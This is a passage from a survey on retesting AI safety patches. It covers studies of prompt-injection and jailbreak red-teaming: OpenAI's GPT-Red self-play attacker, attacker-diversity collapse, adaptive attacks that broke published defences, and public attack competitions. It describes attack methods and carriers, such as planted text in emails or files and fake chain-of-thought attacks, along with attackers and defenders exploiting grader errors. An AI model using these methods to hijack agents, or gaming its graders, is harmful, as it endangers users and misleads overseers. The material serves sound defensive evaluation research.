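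PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. In the last row, switching from RL-Hammer's attacks to PISmith's raised the success rate from 15.0% to 20.0%. Both figures describe patched models, so this does not mean that a patch made a model worse than before. The difference is also only two tasks out of 40, and two of the other differences are one task each. Only the eight-task gap for Qwen3-4B under reinforcement learning is large, and even that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a more successful attacker reliably yields a better defender, but it does not show that such an attacker yields a worse one.

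Supervised training gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it also left the models completing fewer harmless tasks. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of the harmless tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.2%. With supervised training, Llama-8B dropped from 39 completed tasks to 15 or 16. It may seem resistant to attacks partly because it now completes few tasks of any kind.

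He and colleagues propose an explanation: PISmith used the same few strategies on more and more tasks. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully that list explained the ChatInject attacks. If a red-teamer keeps finding new strategies, this score should rise as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising or slowly fell after the first 50 training steps. Both red-teamers have mechanisms meant to encourage variety, but these operate on the text of an attack, so an attacker can satisfy them by rewording one strategy. A defender that trains on thousands of such rewordings may learn a single family of attacks very thoroughly.

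The researchers then built a red-teamer that earns an extra reward for successful attacks that don't fit any strategy on its current list. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. In all four settings, attacks succeeded least often against defenders trained on this red-teamer's attacks, with success rates between 2.5% and 20.0%. This fits the explanation that narrow coverage had limited the earlier training, but the new red-teamer also broke the most tasks and supplied the most attacks, which could also account for the result. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the strategy grader against human labels or shown that narrow coverage was the only cause.

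The full defence tries to teach the general rule directly by training the agent to check whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves something the user asked for. This training cut ChatInject's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46.19% to 1.43% of 420 test cases. The agent also completed slightly more harmless tasks than the unpatched model, 64.95% against 61.86%, so refusal does not explain the improvement. The test was still fairly close to the training in some respects. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo and shares its tools for email, calendars, banking and files, as well as some attacker goals such as transferring money. The adaptive attacks also used their standard prompts, which contained nothing about this defence.

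Chen and colleagues found that the model learned narrowly even when the patching agents never saw the test questions. One team of agents knew only a prompt-injection benchmark's name, a short description of it and their methods' scores. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but when the researchers tested each team's best method on three benchmarks it had not worked on, the average change was close to zero.

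### Tests that the patching system could not see

A3 sets aside about a tenth of its hypotheses to test whether a fix generalises, and the model never trains on them. The system that patches the model also designs this test, with one of A3's agents choosing the hypotheses by looking for those that differ most from the training set. However, they all descend from the same original example, and a log shared by all of A3's agents records which ones are in the test.

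Zhang and colleagues therefore also used outside benchmarks, though only for sycophancy and political neutrality. On A3's own set-aside requests, the patched Qwen model gave sycophantic answers 5.3% of the time. On the outside benchmark, its sycophancy rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests use different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the 5.3% would think the problem was almost solved when much of it remained. The outside score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. For the third failure that A3 tackled, a type of jailbreak that combines several simpler techniques, Zhang and colleagues report only tests that A3 generated itself.

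Chen and colleagues hid their test more thoroughly. For each of ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers stored another benchmark under a separate user account, where only the evaluation program could read it. On all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the unpatched model on the hidden one.

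The hidden benchmarks had new content, but Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks. For example, a fix for lying under pressure was tested against a new kind of pressure, but it did not have to stop a model from lying when told to. The hidden test for power-seeking used a different set of games drawn from the same benchmark. The hidden jailbreak test differed more from the visible one, using an unseen family of jailbreaks and a different grader.

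The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so those benchmarks were no longer a fully independent test. For a more independent one, they used Petri, an auditing tool, to have another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invent new scenarios and grade the results. Models patched with the chosen methods did better than the unpatched models on almost every failure and conversation length.

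Petri's results also hint that, once benchmark scores are high, further gains can stop predicting safer behavior in the audit. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so the gains on the visible benchmarks between the middle and the top had no detectable effect in the audit. For prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the pattern as an open question.

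A later experiment lacked this independence. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to raise its score on the Petri audit itself. The trained model reached 65%, not far below the released model's 72%. Because the agent had tried over 50 solutions against this audit, the 65% is weaker evidence of general improvement than the Petri results in the main experiment.

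RvB's replays were less independent than any of these tests. RvB defined them so that each guardrail faced attacks from the current round or earlier ones, and the guardrail's rules came from those same attacks. RvB also used the same harmless prompts to validate each new set of rules and to measure wrongful blocking. The replays could show that new rules had not undone old ones.

*RvB* also tested the guardrail on four outside jailbreak benchmarks, whose attacks it had not met. The share of prompts blocked rose from 96% to 99% on JailbreakBench and reached 100% on AdvBench. The paper takes this as evidence that the guardrail learned fundamental principles of defence, but the initial guardrail already blocked most JailbreakBench prompts, probably because GPT-4o-mini, the model that applies the rules, could recognise them unaided. The outside prompts were also far easier to block than the red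 team's own attacks, none of which the guardrail stopped in the early rounds.

### Why the experiments disagree

RvB's conclusion seems to conflict with *PIPETTE*'s finding that thousands of training attacks can leave a defender open to other strategies. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how hard the tests were. *PIPETTE* used 40 tasks on which simpler attacks had already worked against an undefended model, and allowed adaptive attacks about 250 attempts at each. RvB's outside benchmarks had no attacker adapting to the guardrail. Its own red team did adapt, and it still beat the final guardrail more often than not, although a successful attack took about 11 attempts on average, up from 1.5 at baseline. Both studies therefore found partial protection under adaptive attack.

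The studies also make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compare a patched model with the unpatched one on a hidden test, while He and colleagues compare how vulnerable different patched models remain. A3's result on sycophancy would count as a success in the first comparison but look poor in the second.

Some of the disagreement is real, and the variety of the training attacks best explains it. The clearest evidence is in Chen and colleagues' study, where the same kind of agent found fixes that carried over when it had to improve several benchmarks at once, but mostly failed to when it had only one. Their jailbreak benchmarks covered three distinct kinds of attack, and a method got no credit unless it improved on all three. The results from He and colleagues' strategy-seeking red-teamer support the same explanation, though less clearly.

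The number of findings in the training data is a poor guide to what a patch will cover, because a thousand attacks from one family may teach the model less than a few dozen from each of several families.

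## When the attacker is a model trained against its own target

In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI announced a model that it had trained to attack its other models. The company argues for automation because human red-teaming takes a long time to organise and can't supply attacks in the number and variety that training needs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) add in OpenAI's technical paper on the model, also titled *GPT-Red*, that a model trained on a limited stock of attacks quickly overfits to them and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

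OpenAI used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, then used it again to test the trained model. Some injections were indirect, hidden in web pages, emails or files. Others were direct, written in the user's own message to override the developer's instructions. For both kinds, GPT-Red supplied the attacks used for the patch and also carried out much of the retest.

### Self-play step by step

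GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI spent about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. For indirect injections, one turn of the training works like this:

1. The system picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one of several defender models to do it.
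2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text and gives GPT-Red a malicious goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft, often many times.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Fixed rules and language models check that it stays within the limits of a realistic attacker, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
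5. The system plants the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely.

Like the agents in *PIPETTE*, the defender can't earn its full reward by giving up. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6, including for over-refusal, and found normal capabilities unaffected.

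The trial runs in the third step make GPT-Red hard to defend against. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over a series of queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts. GPT-Red also has grey-box access that most outsiders lack. It often sees the probability the defender assigned to each piece of its output, and sometimes sees the full record of the defender's actions.

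In smaller runs on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker succeed more often each time it found a new strategy, then less often as the defender learned to resist it. The attacks started simple and became more elaborate. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender.

Defenders trained this way also ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn. However, the robustness score was an average over six sets of direct injections, five of them written by OpenAI's attacker models, so a defender trained against a similar attacker had an advantage.

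### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that earns its reward only for success has no reason to vary its methods. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common training rule that makes the mechanism easy to see. The attacker writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request. Each scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the training then strengthens or weakens each attack according to its advantage:

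advantage = (score − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose four of the 16 attacks work. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The formula doesn't reward variety, so if three of the four successes use the same strategy, that strategy gets three-quarters of the total positive advantage, and the next batch will probably contain more of it.

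Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in preliminary experiments with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. They therefore trained it against many defenders, especially ones robust to different types of attack, so that no single strategy would beat them all. In one early run, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them. This is only indirect evidence of variety, because an attack can fail on a second model even if only its wording was tailored to the first. Wallace and colleagues also report strong diversity in the finished GPT-Red's attacks, but they judged this by reading the attacks, which is a weaker check than counting attack families.

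Such counts are rare. According to *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, most earlier systems for prompt injection optimise for success and the number of queries but not explicitly for diversity. Google's pipeline for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published how many the pipeline covers.

Tava measured the narrowing directly, with a criterion fixed before training. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and the defender was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. For each of 26 harmful requests kept out of the training, the attacker wrote eight attacks, and an embedding model converted each one into a list of numbers so that similar texts lay close together. Tava then calculated:

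diversity retained = average distance between the trained attacker's attacks ÷ average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks

A run counted as narrowed only if it retained less than 0.75, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that value, and the attacker remained effective. Effectiveness required, among other things, that the attacker's first attack on each request succeed at least ten percentage points more often than before training. Tava measured this success against the original, unpatched defender.

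| Check | Diversity retained (runs 1, 2, 3) | First attacks that worked (runs 1, 2, 3) | Runs meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% | – |
| Round 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% | None |
| Round 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% | None |
| Round 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% | All three |

This result is weaker because Tava decided to end the experiment at round 12 after seeing all three runs drop below the threshold, though budget was part of the reason. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together on this measure. After an adjustment for length, the runs retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with confidence intervals that stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75. So the attackers' range did narrow, but perhaps by less than the criterion required.

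The mix of strategies shifted too. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, but 63% of the successes in the last three batches of training attacks. Their share varied widely between runs, and by the end it was 79% in the first run and only 32% in the third.

For a retest, the most important result in the table is that the attackers' success rose as their diversity fell. Even against the defender that was training on their attacks, their median success rate rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. A developer who watches only the success rate would conclude that the red team is improving and miss that it is searching a smaller and smaller part of the attack space.

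Tava had no comparison run with a fixed defender, so it can't show whether the contest itself caused the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a design that adds one. If the defender's adaptation is the main cause, the narrowing should weaken or disappear when the defender is fixed. The GPT-Red experiments give some reason to expect otherwise, since attackers trained against a fixed defender were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

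### What each test of GPT-5.6 shares with its training

Wallace and colleagues took several steps to keep test material out of GPT-5.6's training. They ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with files and tools. They had GPT-Red attack the finished model in new scenarios copied from a 2025 public competition, and they replayed the human attacks recorded there. For direct injections, they used five sets of attacks from their own attacker models and TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game.

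| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks | Attacker | Scenarios | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | New, from the same batch | Same | Same | Probably the same | Over 50% resisted |
| One held-out dataset per domain | New | Same | New tasks in familiar domains | Probably the same | Over 50% resisted |
| Agentic coding | New | Same | New domain | Probably the same | Over 50% resisted |
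| New exercise with GPT-Red | New and adaptive | Same | New | OpenAI's own | Under 4% of attempts worked |
| Human attacks from 2025 | Recorded earlier | People | New | OpenAI's own, with a human check | 100% resisted |
| Five sets of direct injections | New, partly from known families | GPT-Red and related models | Similar | Largely the same kind | 95.9% resisted on one family |
| TensorTrust | Recorded earlier | People | New | Code that looks for a fixed phrase | Better than GPT-5.1 |

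The attacks held out from each training environment were probably scored with the same check that environment used in training to decide whether an attack worked. This is an inference, based on that check being the natural way to score them. The best result on the first three kinds of test was 89%.

Training on the weaker attacks and testing on the stronger ones is harder than splitting them at random, but it doesn't separate the attack families, so one version of a strategy can be in the training set and another in the test set. The coding test's scenarios are more independent because GPT-5.6 had no robustness training in coding, although the attacker, GPT-Red, had trained in coding environments. Resisting more than half of the attacks under these conditions is a real achievement, but almost half still worked in the worst case. Some of those may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues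 warn that noisy or ambiguous labels sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%.

The 95.9% is for "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of them. The change is too large to be chance and is strong evidence that OpenAI blocked most of this family of attacks. But an early version of GPT-Red had discovered the family, and later versions supplied attacks for training, so GPT-5.6 had probably been trained against it. The comparison also spans several generations of models, which differ in much more than this patch.

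### Replay and fresh search in the same scenarios

Only the two tests with recorded human attacks used attackers who had no connection with OpenAI's training. Both replay attacks that people wrote against other models before GPT-5.6 existed. The 2025 attacks also left little room for improvement, because by OpenAI's count human attackers had broken GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the competition's scenarios.

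GPT-Red's new exercise used the same kind of scenarios, which makes it useful to compare its attacks with the human ones. The human attacks never worked on GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red's occasionally did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% against Sol (the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models), 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. So GPT-5.6's perfect score on the replay did not mean that it was safe in such scenarios, even from an attacker whose work it had trained on.

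OpenAI calculates these low rates by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender. By that measure, if GPT-Red broke every scenario on its 25th query, its success rate would be only 4%. The better-known figure of 84%, for GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1, is a share of scenarios, so comparing it with the 3.77% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

An attacker can also keep trying. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a success rate of about 3.8% lets a sizeable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one in a run of fifty would succeed about 85% of the time, though the real successes probably cluster in the weaker scenarios.

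GPT-Red's failures against GPT-5.6 are some evidence of robustness, because GPT-Red is a strong attacker. It passes Kaur's test of being able to break a system known to be weak, having succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. It also broke into a live vending-machine agent at OpenAI's office after practising on a simulation. On ten held-out data-theft tasks, it kept making progress on the hard ones after an untrained GPT-5.5 had stalled. But its record against older models overstates how well it can find weaknesses in GPT-5.6, because training on GPT-Red's attacks was most likely to remove the weaknesses it is best at finding.

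OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6. In the exercise, GPT-Red could revise an attack after each reply, but it had not been trained against this defender. In the self-play runs, an attacker's success rate dipped just after the defender learned its latest strategy and recovered when further training led the attacker to another. If the exercise took place during such a dip, GPT-5.6 would look more robust than it would after GPT-Red had trained against it. OpenAI could check this by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the exercise.

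### Comparing generations of models

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release. But OpenAI had been training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors for about six months, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. Part of the fall therefore reflects the models' increasing exposure to one line of attackers. A neutral test would use an attacker unrelated to any used to train the models.

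OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the precursors were first used with GPT-5.2, as Wallace and colleagues say, or with GPT-5.3, as the announcement says. The difference affects how to interpret OpenAI's results on an older test of known injections in material from connected services such as email. Resistance on that test rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and was close to 100% from GPT-5.4 on. If the precursors were first used with GPT-5.3, they did not contribute to the largest gain.

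The choice of attacks can also skew such a curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the successor to GPT-5.6, includes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models designed against earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. A new model would look better on such a set even if attacks designed for it worked just as well.

Results for Astra also allow a rough comparison between OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, and an outside source of attacks. Astra resisted GPT-Red's indirect injections on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, used 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026. It estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 27.0% of cases for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a fall by a factor of about three.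 If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a 3.5-fold fall.

Astra was more robust in both tests, but the improvement looks about five times larger when measured by the developer's own training partner. The different attackers may not account for the whole gap, because the tests also used different scenarios and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan's attacks were also recorded months before Astra's release.

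### When the training reward is also the judge

In self-play, the attacker learns from the grader's scores, including its mistaken ones. If the grader counts a harmless answer as a successful attack, it rewards the attacker for eliciting more such answers. One of OpenAI's five sets of direct injections consists of short messages that exploit ambiguities in the task or in the code that scores it. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly use such tricks. A defender can then raise its score by learning which answers the code accepts, even if its earlier answers would have satisfied any sensible user.

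Self-play also makes a grader's blind spots worse. Attacks that cause a harm the grader misses get no reward, so training makes the attacker less likely to write them. A person on a red team might see the harmful answer and report the grader's mistake, but a trained attacker shifts to other attacks.

OpenAI tries to limit these errors. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Filters reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask for it in another form, because the answer would teach the attacker nothing new. In August 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's results on an updated set of direct injections. It had also improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit. Sol failed on 0.05% of the updated injections, but this figure isn't comparable with results from before the update.

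People can correct a shared grader's mistakes, but only in the results they check. In the replay of the 2025 attacks, the grader recorded one success against GPT-5.6. A person found that this was a mistake, and correcting it brought the model's score to 100%. Checking only apparent successes can only lower the measured attack success rate, because it can't find successes that the grader missed.

The shared grader also affects the success rates in Tava's study. The same classifier rewarded the attacker during training and judged whether its later attacks worked, so some of the increase may come from attacks that exploit the classifier's errors. Tava acknowledges that the classifier's scoring may have contributed to the shift towards fictional and hypothetical requests, and did not have people audit the results. A second grader not used in training could re-mark the same answers. If the success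 rate dropped sharply, much of the attacker's apparent skill would have come from exploiting the first grader's errors.

### Outside GPT-Red's main training

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. They also caution that its higher success rate does not make it better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it does not produce. OpenAI presents it as an addition to human and outside red-teaming, with further safeguards and monitoring around the model.

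GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection rose, but OpenAI found that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on multi-turn jailbreaks taken from internal red-teaming exercises. OpenAI was still revising that test and called its results directional, so the results don't rule out a modest gain. But they give no sign that learning to ignore planted instructions also taught the model to refuse harmful requests from a persistent user.

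For Astra, OpenAI added tests with attackers that had not supplied training data. Half the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreaks came from such an attacker, and OpenAI described the multi-turn attackers as "quite different from the attackers used for training". Astra improved on earlier models in the multi-turn test, which is better evidence of general robustness than another low score against GPT-Red. The fixed sets allow a more direct check because they include prompts from both a training attacker and a held-out one. Any gap between the scores on these two groups of prompts would indicate how much of Astra's resistance is specific to the attackers used in its training.

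## Returning red teams and new attackers

OpenAI could keep some attacker models out of Astra's training and use them later as a test. This is harder with people, because specialists who have attacked one version of a system remember what they learned and can use it against the next. A developer planning a retest has to decide how much of that experience it wants the attackers to have.

### The case for bringing a team back

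Four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month from June 3, 2026, while OpenAI changed its policies and filters in response to their findings. OpenAI argues that partners from earlier launches already know how it classifies harms and how its safeguards work, so they don't have to relearn this for each model. Many of their red-teamers also accumulate techniques over the years.

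There is a good argument for using a returning team when time is short and the system is complicated. GPT-5.6 Sol combines a model trained to refuse with classifiers that monitor its internal activity and a second model that reviews suspicious conversations. OpenAI let the testers see the classifiers' verdicts in real time, along with the second model's reasoning. A team that had used this kind of grey-box access before could start testing the likely weak points at once, while a new team might spend much of the month working out what the verdicts meant.

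A returning team also makes it easier to compare two versions of a system. Suppose a team with the same access both times took two days to find a universal jailbreak in the old version and two weeks in the new one. The team has probably not become worse at its job, so the new version is probably harder to break in the ways the team knows. Two weeks by a new team would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how long that team would have needed with the old version.

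OpenAI's account of the private testing lacks the figures for such a comparison. OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings before launch, but not how many there were or how long each took to find. Readers therefore can't tell whether the teams ran out of ideas or just time. The statement also covers only known vulnerabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute expects further red-teaming to find more universal jailbreaks like those it found.

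The main drawback of a returning team is that it will probably overlook the same attack families it overlooked last time, and the developer will have had no findings from those families to patch. Experience can make this worse, because people tend to begin with attacks that have worked for them before, which the developer has already patched. After several launches with the same partners, a developer may have fitted its safeguards to their habits, much as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

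### Measuring a patch in minutes per attack

An early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates both sides of this argument. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to screen a story-writing model's output. The classifier had to reject any new sentence in which a character was injured, and an attack succeeded if the classifier accepted such a sentence.

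The researchers patched the classifier over three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything they had collected so far.

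They then had contractors attack the original classifier and the patched ones over the same period. Each contractor got a randomly chosen classifier each day and did not know which it was. The table gives the average time to find one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Contractors' method | Original classifier | Classifier after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
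| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

This design is better than testing before and after the patch because contractors get faster with practice. If they had attacked the original classifier first, their improvement would have hidden part of the patch's effect. Measuring the time per attack also revealed a difference between the classifiers that an ordinary test could not. In a test on 100,033 new story passages, the original classifier and the patched ones each missed only two or three of the 2,447 passages that contained injuries.

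The patch therefore about doubled the time an attack took, at least for attackers working as these contractors did, but 26 minutes is still not long. The tool the contractors used in the retest had also supplied the last round of training attacks.

The contractors' attacks also made the remaining failures look milder than they were. Against the more robust classifiers, the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implied. A researcher who rated ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had targeted, found those on the patched classifiers somewhat less severe. But when the researchers used the same tool themselves, they found worse failures, including direct injuries. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this partly to the researchers searching in different ways.

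Another finding supports using a returning team. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start. The contractors probably found them only after the patches had closed off easier routes. A returning team can therefore find different weaknesses after a patch, because its earlier attacks no longer work.

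### Twelve published defences against new attackers

Designers of defences often test their own work, and outsiders can get very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

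The team used two main automated methods. In the first, they gave a language model a defence's published description, then trained it by reinforcement learning to attack that defence. The second was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts so far.

Defences that had trained a model on known attacks did badly. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for prompt injections, using AgentDojo's recorded attacks. The search raised this to 96%. The trained attacker beat StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, in every case tested, and had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Data Sentinel, which tries to detect injections with a hidden key, had originally missed almost none. The trained attacker evaded it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

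A retest needs a comparison with an unpatched system, and Nasr and colleagues provide one for seven other defences. The figures below are all for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Recorded attacks succeed | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
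|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the recorded attacks, but the search broke most scenarios with either defence in place. Where it succeeded, its first success took a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate by 29 percentage points, but the agent then completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as before.

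Recorded attacks were even less useful with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They never worked on it, with or without a defence, so replaying them would have given a 0% success rate both before and after the patch. The search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios and the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

### What a crowd of people added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo scenarios. The participants beat all 40 challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, without knowing which defence, if any, they faced.

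People and the search faced the same task in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This does not mean that a typical person beats the search, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

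The crowd in the competition had an advantage largely because so many different people kept trying. Only 0.3% of submissions worked against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and defended by MELON. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a team that made 100 attempts would find nothing 74% of the time.

New attackers may not account for all of these results, because the study's attacks were also adaptive and had much larger budgets than the tests in the original papers. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks that the search produced, so the defences' own designers could have found many of the failures. Nasr and colleagues also advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand, because designers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. The clearer difference is that the outsiders had a reason to want the attacks to work.

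### Public competitions and their regulars

A developer that wants many new attackers can enter its models in a public competition. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge for AI agents invited security researchers around the world to compete for money. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers continuously added successful submissions to benchmarks and live leaderboards. A new participant's attack could therefore become part of a fixed test before the competition ended.

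A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks that the organisers drew from the competition's submissions. The attacks cover 41 harmful behaviours by agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. The organisers removed duplicates and took up to nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour.

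Some combinations had fewer than nine successes, and some had none. A model may have resisted every attempt, or participants may have spent their time on easier prizes. The scoring rules and prize money affect where participants in an open competition search, so gaps in its results call for the same caution as gaps in a small team's results.

The organisers kept most of the attack texts private, but they gave each participating developer all the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. A developer can use its share to find and fix weaknesses, but once it has trained on those attacks, rerunning them only repeats attacks the model has already seen. Attacks on a competitor's closed models are better for a later test, since the organisers did not share those with the developer.

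*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists repeated rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition from late 2025 to August 2026. Attackers who return for later rounds will already know the platform and the kinds of scenario it uses. But open entry lets newcomers join each time, unlike a contract with a fixed team.

Tests that cover many developers' models can also check whether an improvement appears outside the developer's own tests. GPT-Red's success rate had fallen with every OpenAI release. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from a benchmark on which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%, so the benchmark could detect a much more robust model. The benchmark's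 scenarios differ from OpenAI's, but the results are a reason to suspect that some of the gain against GPT-Red was specific to GPT-Red.

### New people with familiar attacks

A team can be new to a system and still pose little threat to it. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than human competitors had, so OpenAI would have learned more about that model's weaknesses from GPT-Red, which it already had, than from those competitors.

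In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It drew its attacks from publicly documented techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI broke the other two models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four.

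Because these attacks could break weaker models, their failure against GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that Sol is harder to break than Grok 4.5. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can break Sol with little effort, because developers can also read about public techniques and have likely trained on them or built filters for them. FAR.AI's testers were independent of OpenAI, but the patch may have already covered many of their attacks.

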